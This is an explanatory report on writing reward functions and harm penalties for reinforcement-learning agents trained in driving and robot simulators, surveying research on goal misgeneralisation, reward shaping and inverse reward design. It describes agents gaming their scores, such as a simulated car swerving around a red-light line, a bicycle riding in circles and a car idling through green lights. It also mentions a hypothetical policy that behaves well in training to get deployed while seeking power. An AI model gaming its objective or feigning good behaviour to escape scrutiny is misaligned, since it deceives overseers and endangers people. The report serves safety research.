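# Objectives and penalties for harm in AI systems trained in simulation, and the tests needed before real use

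## Reward functions, policies and simulators

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula scores what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, walking robots and drones. A half-trained car is dangerous, so most of the trial and error takes place in a simulator, a computer program that imitates the vehicle and its surroundings. The safety of people who later encounter the machine therefore depends partly on how well people write the formula, including what it deducts when a person gets hurt, and how well they build the simulator.

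### A delivery robot and its score

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a depot to an office. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's *state* as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines its future behaviour, however it reached that state. Position, heading and speed might be enough for the robot. How much to include depends on the job. The textbook leaves the engine and tyres out of the state for a car crossing a city but includes them for a racing car. If the state doesn't include a passer-by's position, no rule based on the state can steer the robot around her.

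An *action* is a command to the motors, such as "turn left" or "slow down". A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a trained neural network, and it often outputs a probability for each possible action instead of a single action.

The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step of behaviour. This robot earns +10 for arriving and −0.1 for each second on the way. The sum of the rewards over one run is the *return*. Suppose the short route, across a courtyard, takes 40 seconds, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6, and the long route, along the street, takes 60 seconds, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. The courtyard route scores higher. It would still score higher if the courtyard were full of small children, as long as weaving between them added less than 20 seconds, because the formula has no term for people.

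The courtyard has a gate that is sometimes locked. When the robot finds it locked, it must turn back and take the street, which makes the trip 100 seconds in all and gives a return of 0. If the gate is locked one day in five, the courtyard averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 over many days, still more than the street's 4. If it is locked more than one day in three, the street has the higher average. Training is designed to raise this average, called the *expected return*. A bad outcome therefore counts only in proportion to how often it happens, which is harmless when the outcome is a locked gate but much less clearly so when it is an injury.

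Many designers also apply a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The first second's reward counts in full, the next one is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the courtyard route (gate open) has a return of about 3.45 and the street about 1.00, so their order is the same as before. But discounting can change the best policy if the robot can also decline a delivery and score 0. Without discounting, any trip shorter than 100 seconds is worth making. With γ = 0.99, the break-even point drops to just under 70 seconds, so the best policy declines an 80-second delivery that the undiscounted formula rates at +2.

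The discount factor is part of the objective the designer specifies, though people tend to treat it as a technical setting. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and noted that nearly all the papers use discounting, because it helps the learning algorithm. For tasks with a definite end, like a drive to a destination, the usual view is that the problem should be stated without a discount.

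Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, where they trained cars to drive to destinations in a simulator called Gigaflow. Every second at a red light delays the reward for arriving, which discounts it further. If the light is long enough, a car can get more reward by running it and taking the penalty than by waiting. They therefore capped red lights in the simulator at 10 seconds. They also applied a small penalty per time step, much like the robot's −0.1, but switched it off whenever the car stood still so that it did not penalize waiting at a junction.

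### How training raises the return

An untrained policy picks actions more or less at random, so the robot mostly wanders around the depot. As Knox and colleagues describe it, training then alternates between estimating from experience how good the current policy is and using that estimate to choose a better one.

Suppose the robot is leaving the depot, the gate is open, and the policy takes each route half the time. The average return from that state, called its *value*, is 5. Runs that turned into the courtyard returned 6, and runs that took the street returned 4. The algorithm therefore raises the probability of turning into the courtyard and lowers the probability of taking the street. The robot then makes new runs with the altered policy, the algorithm re-estimates the values, and the cycle repeats until the return stops rising. For small problems with fully known dynamics, Gammelli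 and colleagues show that alternating between estimating values and improving the policy leads to the best possible policy, given enough rounds. This guarantee does not cover a neural network learning to drive from samples.

With enough samples, the cycle can still produce remarkable results. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues followed their cars' progress in a test scene where an obstruction narrows several highway lanes to one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. At 10 billion, the cars starting in the left lane sometimes got through, and at 100 billion every car got through reliably. The network learned this from the score alone, without being programmed to merge or shown a human doing it.

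Many autonomous machines use a *planner* instead of learning this way. A planner searches on the spot for a good sequence of commands, using a model of how the vehicle moves. The designer still writes a formula to define "good". Gammelli and colleagues use a cost to be minimised, made up of a *running cost* that accumulates along the way and a *terminal cost* that depends on where the machine ends up. A cost multiplied by −1 is a reward, so the delivery robot's formula can be written in this form, with a running cost of 0.1 per second and a terminal cost of −10 at the office.

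The same problem arises in the textbook's racing example, where the only objective is to minimize lap time. The solution is full throttle with the steering at its physical limits, which is mathematically correct but uncomfortable for passengers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical case, PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that won a 2023 driving competition. It predicts where nearby road users will be over the next four seconds, assuming they keep their present velocity. It then generates 15 candidate paths, scores each for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. The planner doesn't learn by trial and error, but someone still had to decide how to weigh progress against comfort.

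### What a simulator contains

A simulator advances in small time steps, using equations of motion to compute the next state from the current state and the chosen actions. In training, Gigaflow's steps last 0.3 seconds, its cars are rectangles, and its world is flat apart from a correction for things like overpasses. Gigaflow detects when two rectangles collide but does not simulate the impact or any resulting damage or injuries. The severity of a crash therefore affects training only through the reward function, which deducts more if the speed was high.

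A real car perceives the world through cameras and other sensors, which a simulator can imitate or leave out. Gigaflow leaves them out and gives each simulated driver the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 nearby road users as numbers, along with the map and the traffic lights, but not the other drivers' intentions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a simulator that renders camera views for training. Rendering makes it slower, at about 50,000 driver steps per second on one graphics processor, compared with hundreds of thousands for simulators that use only numbers.

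In Gigaflow, the policy being trained controls every moving road user, from pedestrians to lorries. This is called *self-play*. To keep the traffic varied, Gigaflow gives each road user different reward weights, so some drive cautiously and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard for no reason. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) also uses self-play for the vehicles, in a simulated copy of the streets of Tartu, Estonia, but its pedestrians walk fixed paths and do not react to anything.

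These choices affect the policy. Distelzweig and colleagues tested policies trained by self-play on 1,000 difficult traffic scenes. The policies averaged about 59 points out of 100 when the surrounding cars ran the same type of policy, about 45 when those cars followed a simple hand-written rule for keeping distance, and 37 when they replayed recordings of human drivers. The replay test is hard in a way real traffic is not, because replayed cars cannot react to anyone.

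The scoring rule for Tartu gives 0.25 points for each waypoint along the route and deducts points for hitting a vehicle or the road edge, crossing a red light, or accelerating harshly. It also gives small rewards for keeping to the lane. These are *shaping rewards*, which are commonly used to guide learning but are not the purpose of the drive. At the strictest setting, hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second deducts 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, and ends the run.

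Real roads have perfect physics and real people, but learning to drive by reinforcement takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on them. Sisask and colleagues give this as the basic reason for training in simulation. One full Gigaflow training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. The simulated cars were still crashing after 100 million steps, but nobody was hurt. More than a year later, *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a newer driving simulator, still calls Gigaflow the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving, while pointing out that all of Gigaflow's maps were synthetic.

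### Training, testing and deployment

A claim that a policy "works in simulation" can refer to its score in training or in testing. *Training* uses the score to change the policy, while *testing* keeps the policy fixed and uses the score only to measure it. A policy may score well in training only because it has adapted to the quirks of one simulator, so a serious test uses situations, and preferably a simulator, that played no part in training. *Deployment* is the use of the policy in a real machine among real people.

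Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran Gigaflow's trained policy unchanged in three simulators built by other groups, and it beat the best specialised system in each. That is a much stronger result than a high training score. However, Gigaflow's training used altered copies of maps from CARLA, one of the three simulators, so that test was not entirely new to the policy. Each test also has its own scoring rule, so the results depend partly on what its designers chose to penalise and reward. CARLA deducts nearly as much for running a red light as for hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, another of the three, ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress.

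Neither project has deployed a policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that they worked entirely in simulation and that they cannot make claims about the physical world until there are methods for transferring the policy to it. Sisask and colleagues intend to put theirs in a car in Tartu. They trained on the city's map, tested in CARLA and in Waymax, the third of Gigaflow's test simulators, and concluded that the policies still hit things and leave the road too often for real use.

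Their project also ran into two questions that are fundamental to simulated training. The first is whether the score measures what people want. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the incoming lane and deducted points for crossing it. In about one in six of the red-light violations they reviewed, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the line. The second question is whether what happens in the simulator will also happen outside it. Any difference is called the *reality gap*. In early runs, the simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the tyres' friction. These were separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other.

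## The argument for fixing the objective before deployment, premise by premise

The Tartu researchers found both of their faults, the swerve around the red light and the impossible cornering, in a simulator, where they injured nobody. Ideally every such fault would come to light that way. The argument for insisting on it has five premises:

1. Training produces behaviour that scores well.
2. Training trades away outcomes that the score omits or underweights.
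3. Some real harms are permanent, so designers should find errors in the score where those errors hurt nobody.
4. A simulator can reveal the errors.
5. An objective and policy that are right in the simulator stay right outside it.

The conclusion is that designers must settle and test the objective, including its terms for harm, before deployment.

The next section tests premise 2, which matters because some omission is almost inevitable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) takes the true reward to be too complex to write down exactly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that leaving terms out does not usually make a formula safe to optimise. The report tests premise 4 later, alongside the evidence on what success in a simulator shows.

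### Does a policy pursue its reward?

Premise 1 is that training produces behaviour that scores well. This seems obviously true, because the training algorithm works by raising the score. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people read too much into it. He says that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, so that they run more readily in similar situations, but that the agent need not end up seeking reward.

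Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and steer towards it, but nothing related to the button, because the network was not processing anything about the button beforehand. If the AI later works out what the button does, it still has no tendency to go after the button.

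Turner agrees that training selects for high reward, but disputes the objection that it must therefore favour machines that seek reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training rooms, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, and a policy that seeks reward earns the same score as one that seeks red objects. Turner also doubts that the mathematical guarantees of reaching the best possible policy apply here. Those guarantees require very thorough exploration, and a real machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

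Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and ask what each reward will strengthen. This counts against the whole five-premise argument, because if no policy is going to maximise the formula, perfecting it looks like wasted effort.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments under the essay. He argued that a policy with a sophisticated understanding of the world that picks actions because it expects them to bring reward will tend to outscore one that just tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought limited exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very demanding condition.

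A policy's training record can't settle this dispute. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several kinds of policy that would all score as well as possible. One seeks reward, another seeks long-term power and behaves well to get deployed, and a third is a collection of narrow habits that happen to fit the training tasks. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that such policies can behave identically in training but produce radically different outcomes in deployment. The original essay adds that when the reward is flawed, the motives the developers intended don't score best, so training selects against them.

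The dispute matters less to premise 1 than it first appears, because the premise is about behaviour, and both Turner and Christiano accept that training selects for behaviour that scores well. The Tartu car learned to swing around the stop line because runs containing the swerve scored well, which did not require the car to want points. A badly written harm term does damage on either view, since it strengthens the wrong habits if Turner is right and gives the policy the wrong target if Christiano is right.

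Turner also limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without using a model of the world to plan. The claim therefore doesn't cover planners like PDM-Closed, which score every candidate path and take the best one. Such a planner does optimize its scoring formula, so any error in the formula directly affects which path it chooses.

Turner's argument weakens the assumption that a correct formula yields a policy aimed at the right thing. Premise 5 depends on that assumption.

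### Permanent harm, and errors that only real use reveals

An experiment with simulated trees shows why it matters whether harm is permanent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a small grid world that earns reward by chopping trees and keeps learning, with no resets. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop sparingly when they are scarce. The agent became good at chopping before it learned any restraint, and it usually cleared the entire grid. It then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct, which no later learning could reverse.

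Learning from mistakes works when the harm can be repaired, as with a dented bumper but not a pedestrian's death. This is a reason to look for errors in a simulator first.

The case against premise 3 is that some errors appear only in real use, however long designers spend in simulation. Shah and colleagues describe anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment as a core difficulty. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when a user called Alice always met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than follow Alice's preferences, and nobody would notice until the pandemic arrived and she asked for a video call. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of training, and any training setting has many fixed features that its designers never thought to vary.

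The usual reply is that developers can start with a small deployment and expand it in steps. Suppose a flaw in the delivery robot injures someone once in 100,000 trips, and engineers need a month after the first injury to find and fix it. If 1,000 robots each make 20 trips a day during that month, they will injure about six more people. With ten robots, the expected number of further injuries is 0.06, but the first injury, which reveals the flaw, would take about 500 days on average to occur.

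Stepwise exposure limits how many people an undiscovered error hurts, but it does not protect the first of them.

Premise 3 therefore holds as a rule about what to do first. Before deployment, designers should look for errors that could cause permanent harm, using tests in which nobody can get hurt. They should still expect real use to reveal other errors.

### The coin game

Premise 5 is that what is right in the simulator stays right outside it. The best-known counterexample comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which uses the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. If the task is to collect the coin, this reward function is exactly right.

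In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers made the wall permeable to check that the agent wasn't heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

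This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything. The failure differs from reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a flawed formula, because the coin agent's formula was correct and the agent scored badly on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both a flawed formula and goal misgeneralisation.

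The same thing could happen with a harm penalty. Suppose every pedestrian in a driving simulator steps out at a marked crossing. A policy that slows down for crossings then earns the same reward as one that slows down for people, no matter how large or well chosen the penalty for hitting someone is. The difference appears only when a person steps out somewhere else.

Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had deliberately set up. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent's inputs included the rewards it was receiving, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

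Another of their experiments changed only the length of the run. An agent trained on 25-step runs learned to collect shields, which protect against monsters. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples, the only source of reward. Training on 100-step runs fixed the problem. A driving simulator that uses only short runs could hide a similar fault.

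### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, but the share needed varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from its rival. With ordinary training on random levels, the wrong goal persisted in two of their three maze tasks until the share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

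Their explanation is based on the expected return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals, a policy that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score can easily leave that loss in place.

The proposed remedy is to train the policy to minimise *regret*, the gap between its return and the best return available in the same level. An automated adversary finds levels with high regret and adds more of them to training. If a simulated mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies more levels with the cheese elsewhere. An idealised version of this method provably prevents goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions usually beat ordinary training, but they sometimes failed, especially when separating levels were very rare. The method also needs a simulator that can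 produce those levels and a reward function that is correct in them, so it can't help with situations that nobody has simulated.

Correcting the reward late in training may not be enough either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again on a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If driving policies behave like these maze agents, adding a proper harm term at the end of training could leave older habits in place. That would be a reason to settle the objective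 before training starts.

All of this evidence comes from games and toy worlds, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so we can't learn much from the examples about how common the failure is. They are still enough to disprove premise 5 as a general rule, because the coin agent failed after only one object was moved, in the same simulator with the same physics.

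### Inverse reward design

One response is to build a machine that takes account of where its reward function came from. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for dirt, grass and targets, and it works well on her test maps. Rob then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight in.

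Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wanted. It has four steps:

1. Record the formula Alice wrote and the training world she wrote it for.
2. For each reward function she might really have had in mind, calculate how likely she would have been to write this formula. The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that produce good behaviour, by their true standards, in the training world.
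3. Combine those likelihoods with a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned beforehand, to get a probability for each possible true reward function.
4. Draw a sample of the plausible reward functions and choose the path whose worst score across the sample is highest.

In the paper, a reward function is a set of weights *w* on features such as the amount of grass or lava along a path. The central formula for step 2 is

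P(written formula | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ)

where φ is the average amount of each feature the robot encounters when it follows the written formula in the training world, and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Alice's training world had no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the lava weight has no effect on the result. Her formula is therefore no evidence at all about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it stays as wide as the prior.

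To illustrate step 4 with invented numbers, suppose each square subtracts 1 point, the short route has six squares, two of them lava, and the detour has ten ordinary squares. A robot that reads the formula literally scores the short route at −6 and the detour at −10, so it crosses the lava. If the lava weight could plausibly be anything from −10 to +10, the short route's worst case is −26. The detour still scores −10, so the cautious robot takes it.

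Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on maps that were 5% lava, after training on maps with none. The method reliably avoided lava when the robot had direct indicators of terrain type, and did nearly as well when it had only raw sensor readings. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label a lava square as a target. This is worrying for cars, because their perception systems also sort what they detect into known categories.

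The method is also as cautious about good surprises as bad ones, so the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. On a public road, where something is always slightly unfamiliar, a car this cautious might hardly move. The true reward function must also be among the possibilities the method covers. The original version allows only weighted sums of features, though *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) removes that restriction for the true reward. Finally, the method works by correcting how a planner interprets its reward formula, but the coin agent had no formula to reinterpret when it acted, only a trained policy.

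### What survives of the argument

Premise 1 still holds for the situations that training covers, and premise 3 still gives a reason to look for dangerous errors in simulation first. If premises 2 and 4 also hold, designers have a duty to test the objective and its harm terms before deployment. That duty does not depend on premise 5, because a policy that runs down simulated pedestrians needs fixing whether or not success in simulation carries over to real streets.

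Without premise 5, though, passing the tests does not show that the machine is safe to release, and no objective is final. Designers need to test the trained policy as well as the formula, using scenes where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, such as one with a pedestrian far from any crossing. They should also record which situations they had in mind when they wrote the formula, because the formula is weak evidence of what they wanted in other situations.

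## What makes an objective fit its task

Premise 2 of the argument is that training trades away outcomes that the score omits or underweights. To test this premise, we need some idea of what a complete score would contain. An objective fits its task if it scores every important outcome that people care about and ranks any two runs as those people would.

The delivery robot's formula passes only the first part of this test. It has terms for arrival and delay, which both matter to the person waiting for the parcel, but none for the people in the robot's way.

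Driving has many more outcomes to cover. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently, so the right formula may vary from place to place. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a formula serves all these people. Showing that a formula is flawed is much easier, because one pair of runs that it ranks in the wrong order is enough.

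### Outcomes, proxies and hints

A *proxy* is a measurement that stands in for an outcome it usually goes along with. The robot's arrival at the office is a proxy for the recipient getting the parcel, and a robot that arrives empty still earns its 10 points. By contrast, the designer could drop a shaping reward, such as 0.1 points for each metre travelled towards the office, after training without changing the robot's purpose. Many shaping rewards are also proxies, since moving towards the office usually goes along with getting there.

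The distinction matters because training makes trade-offs. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car scored on fuel use and collisions. People care about both, so if the weights are right, a car that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash has made a good trade. If the formula also rewards staying in the middle of the lane, the car may give up some safety for better centring, which raises its score but makes the drive worse.

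Two standard textbooks that Knox and colleagues quote therefore advise designers to reward results and leave the method to the machine. Designers often ignore this advice because an untrained robot might wander for thousands of runs without reaching the office, and a reward it never receives cannot change its behaviour. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and listed such sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges.

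### How a progress bonus rewards driving in circles

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows how a hint can go wrong. A bicycle can be in any of four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position scores 100 − 3 = 97.

To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points to each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. Going forward and back again earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely, so heading for the goal is no longer the best policy.

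In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to take the bonus back whenever the bicycle retreats. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form in 1999. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and add this bonus to every move from *s* to the next state *s′*:

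F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Their theorem is that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. They shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

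For the bicycle, Klassen uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, with no discounting. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus. The direct ride earns 106 points instead of 97, but every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9.

The potential at the end of a run needs to be set carefully, especially when some runs end badly. If the bicycle crashed at the fourth position and the run ended with the potential still at 9, it would keep a 9-point bonus for getting that far. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes that bonus. The 9 left over at Klassen's goal causes no problem, because that run can end only by reaching the goal.

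This kind of bonus can change how quickly a policy learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the learner would then have almost nothing left to learn. Designers don't know these values in advance but can estimate them. For example, in a grid where 80% of moves succeed, dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a reasonable estimate of the number of moves needed. The negative of that estimate can serve as the potential.

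Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit in practice depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task's other rewards, and that shifting the potential function can increase it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginally faster learning for a humanoid robot, although the bonuses were easier to tune than ordinary ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies.

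These guarantees all preserve the designer's original objective. If that objective omits pedestrian safety, a shaping reward that meets the guarantees will help the machine learn more quickly to ignore pedestrians.

### What Knox and colleagues found in 19 papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving to see how researchers write rewards. They included every paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They chose 10 of the 19 arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers to fill in missing details.

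Thirteen of the 19 clearly used shaping, and another two arguably did. Their formulas rewarded cars for staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

Eight of the 13 were among the papers chosen for close study. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed a guarantee like the 1999 theorem. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping, and only three reported the return their policies earned. If a policy in one of the other five crashes a lot, a reader can't easily tell whether training failed to maximise the formula or the formula was bad.

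Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, the first of which is for unsafe shaping. Two others compare crashing with staying parked and concern how large a penalty should be. The remaining five apply to any objective.

A designer can check a formula for loopholes by taking a run that contains bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the formula probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed them and adjusted the formula.

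A system is neither rewarded nor penalised for outcomes that its objective leaves out. If a self-driving car's objective rewards progress but omits comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Leaving out progress is just as bad. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move.

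An objective can include redundant outcomes. For example, a formula that penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs, then deleting the duplicate repair penalty.

Researchers on eight of the papers described how they designed their reward functions, and all eight used trial and error. They trained a policy, watched how it drove, adjusted the reward function and repeated the process until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues accept this for a separate shaping reward, or when designers learn something about what they want by watching the policy. Otherwise, they argue, the designers are changing the task to suit one learning method.

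Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. These details affect what the system is rewarded for. For example, a penalty of 0.1 points per step subtracts 1 point per second at ten steps per second, but only 0.5 points at five.

Most of these papers date from 2017 to 2020, and they describe research systems, so the survey is not evidence about the cars now on public roads. It does show how easily competent people get objectives wrong. Knox and colleagues had trouble themselves writing a good term for progress. The obvious choice, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though they would much rather use the second.

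### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how trial and error affects a reward function. They used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

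A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1. After discarding obviously wrong combinations, they had 5,196 reward functions. They trained 10 agents on each one, then repeated the experiment with different settings and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true score.

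The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. One function led to an average of about 12,600 well-fed steps over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with 0.8.

Changing the discount factor can change the best policy, which explains some of this. The learning rate controls only how far each update moves the agent's estimates, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, yet the correlation between two learning rates was still just 0.11. A reward function may therefore perform well in the designer's own tests because of the settings used in them.

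Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward function and train an agent for the same task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final functions had a best policy that matched the true score, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 people (53%) had written reward functions that specified a different task from the one they intended.

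One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step without eating, even though the values seem to rank the conditions sensibly by how pleasant they are. Most participants chose rewards by ranking conditions in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The mistake resembles the bicycle's progress bonus. The reward gave the agent points for staying in a moderately good state, while a potential-based reward would have given points for moving from a worse state to a better one.

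All but one of the participants added hints, even though the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone. Of the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. This is a small experiment on a toy task, but the participants knew the true score exactly and had only four numbers to choose, while people designing objectives for driving have neither advantage.

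### CaRL and the car that waited at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues tried to solve the problem by removing most of the reward's hints about how to drive. They started with Roach, a popular system for CARLA whose reward adds up several terms, including how closely the car matches a "desired" speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules compute these desired values, so the reward largely specifies how to drive.

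The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car there earns the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, the car sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, which earned a lot of reward with no risk of a collision. In many training runs, the car eventually stopped doing this. Even so, one fully trained car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 once it was through.

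The replacement, called CaRL, has one source of reward:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. The factors p₁, p₂ and so on are *soft penalties*, which equal 1 when the car is driving properly and less when it is not. Driving 4 km/h over the limit halves the reward for that step. A collision forecast within the next second also halves it, so the two together reduce it to a quarter. Driving in the oncoming lane reduces it to zero. A collision, a red-light violation or any of four other serious failures ends the run. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for collisions and red-light violations, and zero otherwise.

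The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car cannot collect unlimited reward by circling or waiting. CaRL's formula also multiplies where Roach's adds, so being well placed in the lane cannot make up for not moving. A parked car earns nothing under CaRL's formula until it moves, whereas Roach's gives it some reward for position and heading if it is well placed in its lane.

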